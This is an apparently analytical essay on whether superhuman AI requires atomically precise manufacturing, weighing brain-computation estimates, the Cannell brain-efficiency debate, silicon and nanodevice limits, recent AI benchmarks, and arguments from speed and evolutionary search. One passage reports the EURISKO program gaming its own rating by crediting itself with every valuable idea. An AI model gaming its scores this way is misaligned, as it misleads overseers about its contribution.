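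Counting the parts of a machine can badly overstate its computing power. Carlsmith tries the method on the V100, a graphics chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip delivers about 10^14. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because it takes many transistors to do one useful operation. Something similar may be true of the brain, where the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons seems to vary in only about ten independent ways. An estimate could also be far too low if it left out something neurons need to do their work.

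Neuroscientists can't yet say which of these errors is more likely, because they don't know what most circuits in the brain are for. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, a chip that engineers understand completely. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processed information.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and puts the probability that it needs more than 10^21 at less than 10 per cent. These are judgements about what would be sufficient, and a more efficient program might need less.

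### Whether neurons do more than synapse counts suggest

Some researchers think that a single neuron is itself a complicated computer, largely because of its dendrites, the branches on which it receives signals. Nearby signals can combine there in ways that simple addition does not capture. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer artificial network to imitate one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The network used about 10^7 FLOP per millisecond. Imitating every neuron in the brain this way would take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

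That result shows a large network can imitate a neuron, but a smaller one might do nearly as well. Beniaguev's team also imitated a detailed simulation fed random signals, not a living cell. In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues found that a far simpler model, which added up the inputs and passed the total through one curve, predicted the voltage in another detailed simulation with over 90 per cent accuracy.

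Other proposals place computation inside the cell. Jack Tuszynski estimated 10^21 FLOP/s by counting possible states in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have suggested that quantum effects in microtubules contribute to thought. If so, FLOP/s might be the wrong measure. But the physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 1999 that the warmth of the brain would destroy such quantum states within about 10^-13 seconds, while a spike lasts about a millisecond. Few neuroscientists accept the proposal, and Carlsmith discusses it only in a note.

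The brain's energy supply is another reason to doubt that it literally performs 10^21 floating-point operations a second. Each operation would have only 2 × 10^-20 joules, enough to erase about seven bits, while a conventional 32-bit operation erases at least 32. A figure as high as 10^21 is better understood as the number of operations per second a digital computer would need to imitate brain cells, which work in a quite different way.

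### The margin on twenty watts

The table shows how many brains a machine could match on 20 watts, the power one brain uses. Each number is a machine's 20-watt speed from the earlier calculation divided by an estimate for the brain. The two estimates are Carlsmith's central figure, 10^15 FLOP/s, and the top of his main range, 10^17 FLOP/s.

| Energy per bit lost | Margin if the brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s | Margin if it needs 10^17 FLOP/s |
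|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 40,000 to 200,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| 100 kT | 300 to 1,500 | 3 to 15 |
| Modern switch | 13 to 60 | 0.13 to 0.6 |
| Projected signal in a conventional chip | 0.6 to 3 | 0.006 to 0.03 |

The 100 kT row is realistic for a molecular computer with ordinary erasing logic, though even that row is optimistic. If a 32-bit multiplication erased 2,000 bits instead of 32 to 160, the machine would equal 24 brains by the lower estimate of the brain's computation, but only a quarter of a brain by the higher one.

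Lower precision would recover much of this loss. Estimates of the information stored in a synapse range from less than one bit to about five, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 one-bit products instead of 576. If the number of erasures falls in proportion, the margins become roughly 220 and 2.

Drexler's rod-logic processor gives a similar result. At 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per second per watt, it would execute 3.4 × 10^17 instructions per second on 20 watts, which is 340 times the lower estimate for the brain and 3.4 times the higher one. These ratios overstate the processor's advantage, because one instruction does less computation than one FLOP.

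A molecular computer would probably outperform the brain at equal power, but if it erases its intermediate results, its advantage is at most about a thousandfold and may be very small. The millionfold advantages in Drexler's writing would require reversible logic or much more power. Takahashi, using rougher numbers, similarly found that physics allows a device to match the brain at modest power, but that going far beyond the brain on conventional digital computers would take a lot of energy.

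More power is easy to get, though. Even if it were only 3 to 15 times as energy-efficient as a brain, a machine that matched a thousand brains would need between 1.3 and 6.7 kilowatts, which an ordinary house can supply. The claim would be in serious doubt only if matching a brain took something like 10^21 FLOP/s, because a molecular computer at 100 kT would then need roughly 700 to 3,300 times the brain's power to match it.

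### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI and its risks, Cannell (2022) argued that there is much less room to improve on the brain than calculations like these suggest. Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, summarises Cannell as claiming that the brain lies on a physical frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a computer can move data in and out of memory). On such a frontier, a designer can improve one only by giving up some of another.

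In 2023 Cannell used the argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who had put the brain's energy efficiency about a factor of a million below the thermodynamic limit. If the brain does 10^15 synaptic operations a second on 20 watts, each uses 2 × 10^-14 joules, or about seven million times the Landauer limit, which seems to support Yudkowsky. Cannell replies that a synaptic operation does much more than erase one bit, and that most of the energy in any dense computer goes on moving signals.

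His calculation for wires treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long. Each must spend about one electronvolt to pass on a bit reliably, or a tenth of that with weaker signals and a lot of error correction. This comes to roughly 10^-13 joules per bit for each millimetre, close to what chips actually use. He then applies the figure to the brain, which on his numbers has about a billion metres of wiring carrying some 10 bits a second:

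10^18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10^-19 joules = 1 watt

He argues that synapses multiply in an analogue way, with the amount of charge that crosses the synapse representing the size of the result. Charged particles cross partly at random, so averaging out the randomness takes many of them. He estimates that 8-bit precision needs about 100,000 particles at about 0.1 electronvolts each. For 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second, that requires roughly 0.1 to 1 watt.

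Wires and synapses together thus need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell assumes the brain runs on about 10 watts, so by his estimate a machine of the same size could be at most 5 to 50 times as efficient.

He also thinks that fast chips waste much of their speed. In a conventional computer, the memory is separate from the processor. Suppose a graphics chip has to fetch 10^15 bits of synapse strengths from memory three centimetres away each time it updates a brain-sized network. At 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, one update would use 3,000 joules, and a hundred updates a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain doesn't have to move its synapse strengths, because each synapse both stores its strength and does the computing. Only the neurons' outputs have to travel, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of those.

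Cannell inferred that by the time engineers could match the brain, they would have used up most of the possible improvements in ordinary hardware. Machine intelligence would then have less room to improve rapidly just by moving to better chips.

### How well the argument stands up

The debate took place on the forum, not in a peer-reviewed journal. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* offered the money because its sponsor was impressed by the analysis but could not judge it himself. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* was one of the critical replies.

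Some of the objections come down to calculations that anyone can repeat, and the figure for wires does badly on them. No law of physics sets a fixed price per nanometre. A short wire on a chip uses energy mainly because the sender has to charge it to the signal's voltage, which takes:

energy = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

For a typical capacitance of 1.3 × 10^-10 farads per metre, a one-volt signal needs 6.5 × 10^-14 joules per millimetre. This is close to Cannell's figure, which he took as strong support for his model. But the energy depends on the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage to a tenth of a volt cuts the energy a hundredfold, to 6.5 × 10^-16 joules per millimetre, while his model allows only a tenfold cut. Ordinary network cable also uses less energy than his supposed minimum of 10^-14 joules per bit per millimetre. It carries 10 billion bits a second in each direction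 over 100 metres, with 2 to 5 watts at each end, which is 2 to 5 × 10^-15 joules per bit per millimetre.

His wire energies therefore describe today's chips fairly well, but they are not a physical limit. Engineers don't yet know how far below them a dense molecular computer could go, because the switches at the ends of each wire need a certain voltage to work.

Cannell also grants that a smaller machine would need less energy for its wires, because they would be shorter. He thinks the brain is probably ten times wider than it has to be, and at most a hundred times. APM promises to make machines smaller, but Cannell objected that they would get too hot. He calculated that a brain a tenth as wide, radiating the same power from its surface, would reach about 1,180 kelvin. But neither brains nor chips cool themselves mainly by radiation. Blood or water can carry the heat to a much larger surface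 elsewhere, and Drexler's coolant would remove 10 watts from a thousandth of a square centimetre. Cannell later said that this part of his argument was not central.

Cannell and his critics were partly addressing different questions about reversible logic. Cannell had limited his claim to conventional machines that erase information, and he doubted that reversible ones would ever be practical at room temperature. His critics objected that he treated the energy that makes a bit reliable as energy that must turn into heat. They are right about the physics, because a reversible machine can in principle recover nearly all of that energy. The 30 per cent saving from Vaire's chip does not establish whether anyone can build a large machine that does so.

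The argument about synapses is also unresolved. Critics asked why the brain has to move thousands of molecules and ions to pass on one signal. Cannell answers that precision requires it, but the strength of this answer depends heavily on how precise synapses really are. In his model, the number of particles quadruples with each extra bit of precision, so 8 bits need about 65,000 particles and 5 bits only about 1,000. He replies that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy, but nobody has measured enough synapses to confirm this. A machine also doesn't have to multiply the way the brain does. A digital 8-bit multiplication that erased 220 bits at 100 kT each would use about 9 × 10^-17 joules. That is less than a tenth of his minimum for a synapse, though it leaves out the energy used by the wires between the gates.

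The most practical reply is that a computer does not have to use as little power as a brain or fit inside a skull. A machine that used 10,000 times the brain's 10 watts would draw 100 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost ten dollars an hour, which is less than many people earn. Cannell agreed that energy is cheap compared with wages, but argued that speed is the harder problem. A single graphics chip of 2021 had enough computing power for a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory. A thousand such chips could hold the network and run a thousand copies of it side by side, but each copy would think only about as fast as a person.

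That is a good argument about computers that keep memory and processing apart. A molecular computer could combine them, as the brain does, and then more power would make it faster. By Cannell's own figures, a brain-like machine running a million times faster than the brain would need about 10 megawatts, less than the 15 that Drexler allowed for his block of sapphire. Drexler's cooling system could remove that much heat from a cube 13 centimetres wide. Even if the brain is as efficient as Cannell believes, a machine could still think far faster than a person if its owners were willing to pay for the power.

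## What nanoscale chips have already given AI

AI companies train and run their models on printed silicon chips, without atomically precise manufacturing (APM). The models' abilities are therefore direct evidence on whether superhuman machine intelligence needs atomic precision. Bostrom's 1998 forecast relied on ordinary chips, which have since reached the speeds it required. Nvidia's H100, a graphics chip that AI companies bought in large numbers from 2023, does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, ten times his lower estimate of the brain's processing speed.

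### How a chip is printed

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a polished disc of silicon called a wafer. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, describes a cycle that goes roughly like this:

1. Deposit a thin film of material on the wafer.
2. Coat the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it.
3. Project ultraviolet light onto the photoresist in the shape of the circuit, through optics that shrink a larger master pattern.
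4. Wash away the exposed photoresist and etch the film underneath.
5. Fire charged atoms into parts of the silicon to change how well they conduct, which creates the transistors, and then strip off the remaining photoresist.

One exposure can pattern a whole chip with billions of transistors, while the scanning probe in Ottawa placed two carbon atoms at a time. The difficulty is lining up the layers. A modern chip has up to 100, and ASML's *How microchips are made* explains that they must align with nanometre precision.

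ASML is the Dutch company that makes the most advanced printing machines. The smallest feature such a machine can print depends on its light and its optics:

resolution = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is the wavelength of its light multiplied by a factor k and divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which ASML produces by vaporising droplets of molten tin with a laser, 50,000 times a second. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, the standard machines have an aperture of 0.33 and print features of 13 nanometres, while the newest have an aperture of 0.55 and print features of 8 nanometres. Both imply a k of about 0.32,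 so reducing k to its limit would let the newest machines print features of about 6 nanometres in a single exposure.

### What "2 nanometres" measures

TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, started volume production of its 2-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025. The name does not mean that any part of the chip is 2 nanometres wide. The journalist Samuel Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that until the mid-1990s the name matched two dimensions, the length of a transistor's gate and half the spacing between neighbouring wires. Each generation made transistors 30 per cent smaller in both directions, which roughly halved their area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). Then the two dimensions diverged, and the name no longer matched the gate length. The 130-nanometre process had 70-nanometre gates, and Intel's 22-nanometre process of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates.

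The names don't even mean the same thing at different companies, as All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* points out. The spacings below are in nanometres, measured from one gate or wire to the next.

| Process | Gate spacing | Wire spacing | Million transistors per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | 48 | 26 | 313 |
| Intel 18A | 50 | 32 | 238 |
| Samsung SF2 | 50 | 28 | 231 |

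At TSMC's density, each transistor takes up about 3,200 square nanometres. A NAND gate needs four, so it occupies a square about 113 nanometres wide. Rintamaki's estimate of 24 nanometres therefore understated the width of a gate on a printed chip. APM's largest advantage would be in size. One of Drexler's gates would be about 2 nanometres wide, and his design would fill a solid block with them, while today's chips have a single layer of transistors.

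Paolo Gargini, who leads the industry's main roadmap, told Moore that lithography would reach its limit around 2029 and chipmakers would then have to stack transistors in layers. Stacking is hard in silicon because the heat needed to make one layer can damage the layer below. ASML expects its newest machines to keep features shrinking into the next decade.

### How much efficiency silicon has left

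Estimates of how much more energy a switch uses than the Landauer limit vary widely. Takahashi's figure for a modern switch is 10^-17 joules, about 3,500 times the limit, though he rounds this up to 10,000. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of a thousand to a million times. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists 10^-16 to 10^-13 joules for a logic gate, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the limit. The higher figures probably include the energy used by the wires.

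A fairer target is the energy a reliable switch needs. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) also puts this at about 100 kT, and Takahashi's switch uses only about 25 times as much. The same paper adds that neural networks tolerate errors, so a chip built for them could use less than 100 kT per switching operation.

A complete operation is much further from the Landauer limit than a single switch is. The H100 draws 700 watts, so each 16-bit operation uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules, about 240 million times the limit. One reason is the number of switches. The chip has 80 billion transistors, which Ho and colleagues calculate is about 148,000 for every operation it completes in a clock cycle.

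To estimate how much better silicon could get, they worked out the least energy for a 4-bit operation, counting both the switches and the wires:

energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

An efficient 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch in any one operation. That gives a minimum of 30 switches, and the researchers allowed up to 3,000 for control circuits and other overheads. They assumed an energy of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch and a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. At the middle of all the ranges, the switches and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules, so improving only one of them would at best halve the total.

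A computer then drew random values from these ranges many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's figure. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the room for improvement could easily be 40-fold or a thousandfold.

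Later work has not replaced this estimate, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still uses it. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much tighter limit of about 10^-13 joules per operation, which would leave only a sevenfold gain over the H100. But one of the two sources it cites is Ho and colleagues, whose own limit for a 16-bit operation is about 3.4 × 10^-15 joules.

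Progress towards the limit has recently been slow. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^12 FLOP per joule as its working figure for AI hardware in 2026, and notes that Nvidia's newest chips are not clearly more efficient than the previous generation, because each chip also draws more power. The working figure is below the H100's rated peak partly because large clusters usually reach only about half their theoretical speed.

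### Devices beyond ordinary silicon

Ho and colleagues left several kinds of nanoscale device out of their estimate. The oldest of these candidates is the carbon nanotube, a cylinder of carbon atoms about a nanometre wide. Some nanotubes can act as the channel of a transistor. In 2013 Max Shulaker, then at Stanford University, and his colleagues built the first nanotube computer. It had 178 transistors and ran at 1,000 cycles a second, according to *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* (2018). It handled one bit at a time and could count and sort numbers.

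By 2019 Shulaker's group had made a 16-bit processor with 14,000 nanotube transistors, which ran a short program that printed a greeting. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) compares this with the largest commercial silicon processor of the same year, which had 39.54 billion transistors, nearly three million times as many. In 2024 researchers at Peking University described a chip for AI arithmetic in *A carbon-nanotube-based tensor processing unit*. The chip had 3,000 transistors, worked on two-bit numbers, and recognised handwritten digits with up to 88 per cent accuracy.

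Nanotubes are hard to make into chips because chemists grow them in bulk, as a mixture of kinds, then have to sort and align them. IBM researchers said in 2012 that a practical chip would need a high density of the right tubes at precise locations. *Overcoming Ambient Drift and Negative-Bias Temperature Instability in Foundry Carbon Nanotube Transistors* (2024) cites a commercial factory process with gates 320 nanometres apart, nearly seven times the spacing in TSMC's silicon chips. A tool that could put each tube exactly where a designer wanted it would help a great deal, so nanotube chips may be an early use for APM if anyone develops it.

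Two-dimensional materials are sheets a few atoms thick, which a gate can switch off cleanly even in a very short transistor. The largest circuits made from them had a few hundred transistors until 2025, when a team in China published *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors*. The processor has 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors and carries out standard 32-bit instructions. It draws 0.43 milliwatts at 1,000 cycles a second, or 4.3 × 10^-7 joules per cycle, about 600,000 times what an H100 uses for a whole 16-bit operation. According to Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025), the team intends it for small devices such as sensors.

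These processors are nowhere near able to run a large AI model. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and *Photons = Tokens* estimates that each one takes about 10^12 floating-point operations. At 1,000 cycles a second and one operation per cycle, the two-dimensional processor would take about 32 years to produce a token. The actual time would be longer, because such a simple processor needs many instructions for each floating-point multiplication.

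Memristors come closer to what AI needs. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can store a number as a conductance (the ease with which it passes current). Engineers arrange memristors in a grid, apply a voltage V to each row, and measure the current I that comes out of each column:

I = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + V₃G₃ + ...

Here each G is the conductance of one memristor in the column. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication and addition, and the grid does both in a single step, in the same place it stores the numbers. This avoids the traffic between memory and processor that Cannell blamed for much of the waste in ordinary chips.

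In 2022 Weier Wan and colleagues described NeuRRAM, a chip with about three million memristors, in *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory*. It classified handwritten digits with 99 per cent accuracy and small colour photographs with about 86 per cent. A model that needs 10^12 operations per token stores something like 500 billion numbers, since each number is usually used in one multiplication and one addition. Holding them all would take about 170,000 such chips, even if every memristor held a full number. Running such a model this way is a long way off, but the obstacles are mostly scale and precision, and computing in memory suits the task.

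Nanowire networks are the least developed of these devices. Researchers scatter fine silver wires at random, and the junctions where the wires cross behave somewhat like memristors. In 2023 Ruomin Zhu and colleagues fed images of digits into such a network as voltage pulses and trained a conventional program to read the resulting signals, which identified 93.4 per cent of the digits correctly. Nobody has shown how to load the billions of values in a trained language model into a random network of wires.

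### How much computing silicon has supplied

While these devices were still classifying digits, companies were buying printed chips by the hundred thousand. The largest published estimate of training computation as of September 2025, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, a language model from the company xAI. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s gets through far less in 30 years:

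10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The training run therefore used about 500 times as much computation as a brain uses in 30 years. If the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, the ratio falls to about 5.

This compares the amount of computation, not ability. Evolution has already shaped a person's brain at birth, while a model starts from random numbers and learns from far more text than anyone could read. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that AI is held back by the lack of a machine with more raw computing power than a brain. If Grok 4 lacked something that a thirty-year-old has, either the brain makes much better use of its operations or the estimates of how many it performs are far too low.

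Silicon compares less favorably with the brain on energy. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, the training run would have taken about 5 × 10^14 joules, or 140 million kilowatt-hours. A brain on 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years.

Companies have covered the difference by building very large power supplies. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts:

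946,000,000 watts ÷ 20 watts per brain ≈ 47 million brains

At 10^12 FLOP per joule, the data centre would perform about 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s with that much power, which equals about 950,000 brains by the lower estimate and 9,500 by the higher one. One brain's worth of computation would use between 1 and 100 kilowatts, which costs at most ten dollars an hour at the earlier price of electricity.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of owning and running an H100. Ho and colleagues put the chip's price at $30,000 in 2023 and the cost of running it for five years at about $3,000, so a chip that used no energy would have been only about a tenth cheaper to own and run. APM could matter more to AI by making chips cheaper than by making them more efficient, but nobody can yet estimate what an atomically precise chip would cost.

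### Where AI exceeds human experts

Mathematics is now one of the clearest cases. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best AI system scored about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and had then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Few mathematicians, if any, could do as well across so many fields. Original research is harder to judge. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can verify, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

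With the right support, an AI system can match people on the unfamiliar puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, but it still falls well short of them under standard conditions. The test puts the player into small interactive games without instructions, and humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best AI score at 0.5 per cent in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions for comparing models. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with extra software, designed by OpenAI, that managed the information it kept in view.

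AI is furthest from a demonstrated advantage over people on long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it put that length at at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Most employers would expect an expert to succeed at more than half of two-day jobs. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported giving AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases with one main model are weak evidence, and newer models may do better.

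### How much of the gap is efficiency

The table compares the efficiency of printed chips, molecular computers and brains. The molecular figure scales the earlier allowance of 2,000 erased bits for a 32-bit multiplication down to about 420 for a 16-bit one. Like the earlier figure, it leaves out the wires.

| Machine | Joules per operation | Operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7 × 10^-13 | 3 × 10^13 |
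| Silicon at its estimated limit (Ho and colleagues) | 3.4 × 10^-15 | 6 × 10^15 |
| Molecular computer at 100 kT | 1.7 × 10^-16 | 10^17 |
| Brain, by Carlsmith's estimates | 2 × 10^-16 to 2 × 10^-14 | 10^15 to 10^17 |

If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, it is about 35 times as efficient as an H100, and silicon could match it without APM. If the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, silicon would probably reach only about a seventeenth of its efficiency, and a molecular computer would roughly match it. Either way, APM would make ordinary computing about twenty times as efficient as the best silicon, or more if engineers could also make it reversible.

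A twentyfold energy saving would be worth a great deal to a company that runs a data centre the size of Colossus 2, but it would not fix AI's remaining weaknesses on the tests above. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the puzzle games came from the same model on the same day, and the 37-point difference was due to software. Chips that used a twentieth of the energy would have let OpenAI run the standard version twenty times for the same electricity, but someone would still have had to find a better way to manage the model's context.

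## Whether more computing power makes a mind that exceeds ours

The last of the five premises is that someone can turn large amounts of computation into superior intelligence. Drexler argued that a brainlike machine with faster parts would think faster. Other writers argue that enough computation could repeat the evolutionary search that produced the human brain, or could let a machine learn more than any person can.

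### A brain built from faster parts

Drexler's argument from speed has four steps:

1. A brain thinks by passing signals among its neurons and by changing the connections between them.
2. Engineers can build a device with the same pattern of connections and the same ability to change them.
3. If every part of a device works a million times faster, the whole device does the same things a million times faster.
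4. Parts built by assemblers would be at least a million times faster than neurons.

For the last step he compared switching and transmission delays in brains and electronics. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches of the 1980s responded a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second, and electrical signals travel about a million times faster. The smaller gain limits the overall speed, so he took a million as his figure. He also expected a brainlike structure to fit into less than a cubic centimetre. That would make the signal paths about ten times shorter and raise the speed advantage above ten million, if engineers could cool the device.

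Step 3 is sound, but step 4 depends on signals faster than mechanical parts can carry. In a rod-logic machine, signals travel at about 18 kilometres a second, only 180 times as fast as a quick nerve signal. Even if its paths were a tenth as long, a purely mechanical brain would pass signals between its parts less than 2,000 times as quickly as ours does. Reaching Drexler's millionfold figure therefore requires electrical or optical links between the parts, and he left electronics out of his detailed designs. Ordinary wires already carry signals fast enough, so this is more a gap in his calculations than a reason to reject the figure.

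Step 2 is the hardest. Drexler imagined placing a mechanical nanocomputer and a set of assemblers beside every artificial synapse to rebuild it as the device learned. Today's AI systems learn without such rebuilding because they store the strength of each connection as a number in memory. With either method, an engineer still has to know which connections to make, and Drexler relied on copying those from a real brain.

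If all four steps hold, the machine does a year of an engineer's design work every ten seconds. Ten seconds at a million times human speed is about 2,800 hours of work, or eight hours a day for nearly a year. Drexler put the electricity for those ten seconds at about a dollar. He added that a large power station could run each of the ten thousand minds in McCarthy's building ten thousand times faster than a person. Together they would do as much thinking as a hundred million people.

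The argument therefore supports greater speed and greater numbers, but not greater quality.

### Repeating evolution's search

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, by trying variations and keeping what worked. Engineers could try the same thing with simulated creatures. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the argument roughly like this:

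1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. It therefore cannot be extremely hard for evolution to produce human intelligence.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution in a reasonable time.
4. So engineers will be able to produce human-level intelligence by running an evolutionary search.

Drexler had described a small success of this kind. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program EURISKO to design a fleet for a naval war game with two hundred pages of rules. The program proposed fleets, simulated battles between them and varied the winners, and each morning Lenat discarded the poor designs. Other players laughed at his fleet, but it beat them. He won again the next year, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit.

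EURISKO also showed how such a search can go wrong. One of its rules of thumb got the highest possible rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer of every valuable idea. A search finds whatever its scoring system rewards, and a good scoring system for general intelligence is much harder to write than one for a war game.

It also takes far more computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much by counting neurons:

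- The world has about 10^19 insects. With as many neurons as a fruit fly (10^5) each, they have 10^24 in total. Adding other animals brings the total to about 10^25.
- Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, so the simulation must cover at most 10^9 years.
- Simulating one neuron in real time takes anywhere from about 1 FLOP/s, for a model that treats many neurons together, to about 10^10 for a very detailed one.

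To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than real time:

low: 10^25 × 10^9 × 1 = 10^34 FLOP/s

high: 10^25 × 10^9 × 10^10 = 10^44 FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44, so their lower figure is a thousand times smaller than their own inputs imply. They also observed that computers had been getting ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, computers would become about 10^15 times more powerful in a century, which would have brought the best supercomputer of 2012 only to about 10^31.

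Molecular computers would not close the gap either. At the efficiency of Drexler's rod-logic processor, 10^31 operations a second would take about 6 × 10^14 watts, about thirty times the power the world uses. Reaching 10^34 operations a second would take more than three times the power of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

A sensible engineer wouldn't repeat all of evolution, though. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence. Much of it favoured other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or even 10^25, and found no good way to decide between these figures. If the factor is 10^10 and their lowest estimate is right, a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could do the search in about a year, but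 if it is 10^5 and their highest estimate is right, no computer anyone has designed could do it. Improving hardware by a factor of twenty or even ten thousand hardly matters compared with that uncertainty.

The argument covers only human-level intelligence, but a search need not stop there. Nothing required evolution to produce the best possible design for thinking, so a search that reached a human-level mind could probably find better ones. For anyone who wants more than speed, the argument's main appeal is that such a search could improve the quality of thinking.

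### What our own existence can prove

Step 2 of the evolutionary argument has a subtler problem, which is that the fact that we evolved might tell us nothing about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Suppose it is so hard that intelligence appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Everyone who wonders how hard it is will still live on one of those planets.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them learns that her room is among the first ten.

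Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random person among those who exist. She starts with even odds on heads and tails. After heads everyone is in one of the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is, so once she learns that she is in one of those rooms, she should think heads a hundred times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that she should favour possibilities in which more people exist. She then starts by thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads, and learning her room number brings her back to even odds.

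The self-sampling assumption confirms the worry when applied to evolution. If the relevant group is intelligent beings that evolved, all of them find that intelligence evolved, however rare it is. The self-indication assumption supports the argument, because there would be vastly more observers like us if intelligence evolved easily, but it does so almost regardless of the evidence. It also implies that anyone who sees the slightest chance of a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain of it, which is a serious drawback in an assumption used to defend a claim about AI.

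The intelligence of octopuses and crows is more useful evidence, because humans could have existed without it. Octopuses remember, communicate by sight and use tools, although their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature at least 560 million years ago. Crows make tools, and their line split from ours about 300 million years ago. This suggests that at least the early steps toward intelligence are not extraordinarily hard. It doesn't show whether the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence was a fluke, or whether the common ancestor already had some very lucky feature, such as neurons.

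AI systems have since added evidence of the same kind, because we would exist whether or not computers could do research mathematics. These systems also needed far less computation than rerunning evolution would. Rerunning it at 10^31 FLOP/s for a year would take about 3 × 10^38 FLOP, some 600 billion times the estimated computation used to train Grok 4. However, the systems learned from text that people wrote, so they started with much of what human intelligence had already produced. They show that engineers can skip most of the evolutionary process when an AI system has human examples to learn from.

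### Learning with more computation

The idea that slow hardware holds AI back is old. An early essay on robot vision, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, described the machines of its day as a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the nervous system at tasks such as seeing. Researchers had hoped that clever mathematics would make up the difference, and the essay criticized them for no longer thinking about the shortfall. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, wrote that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines.

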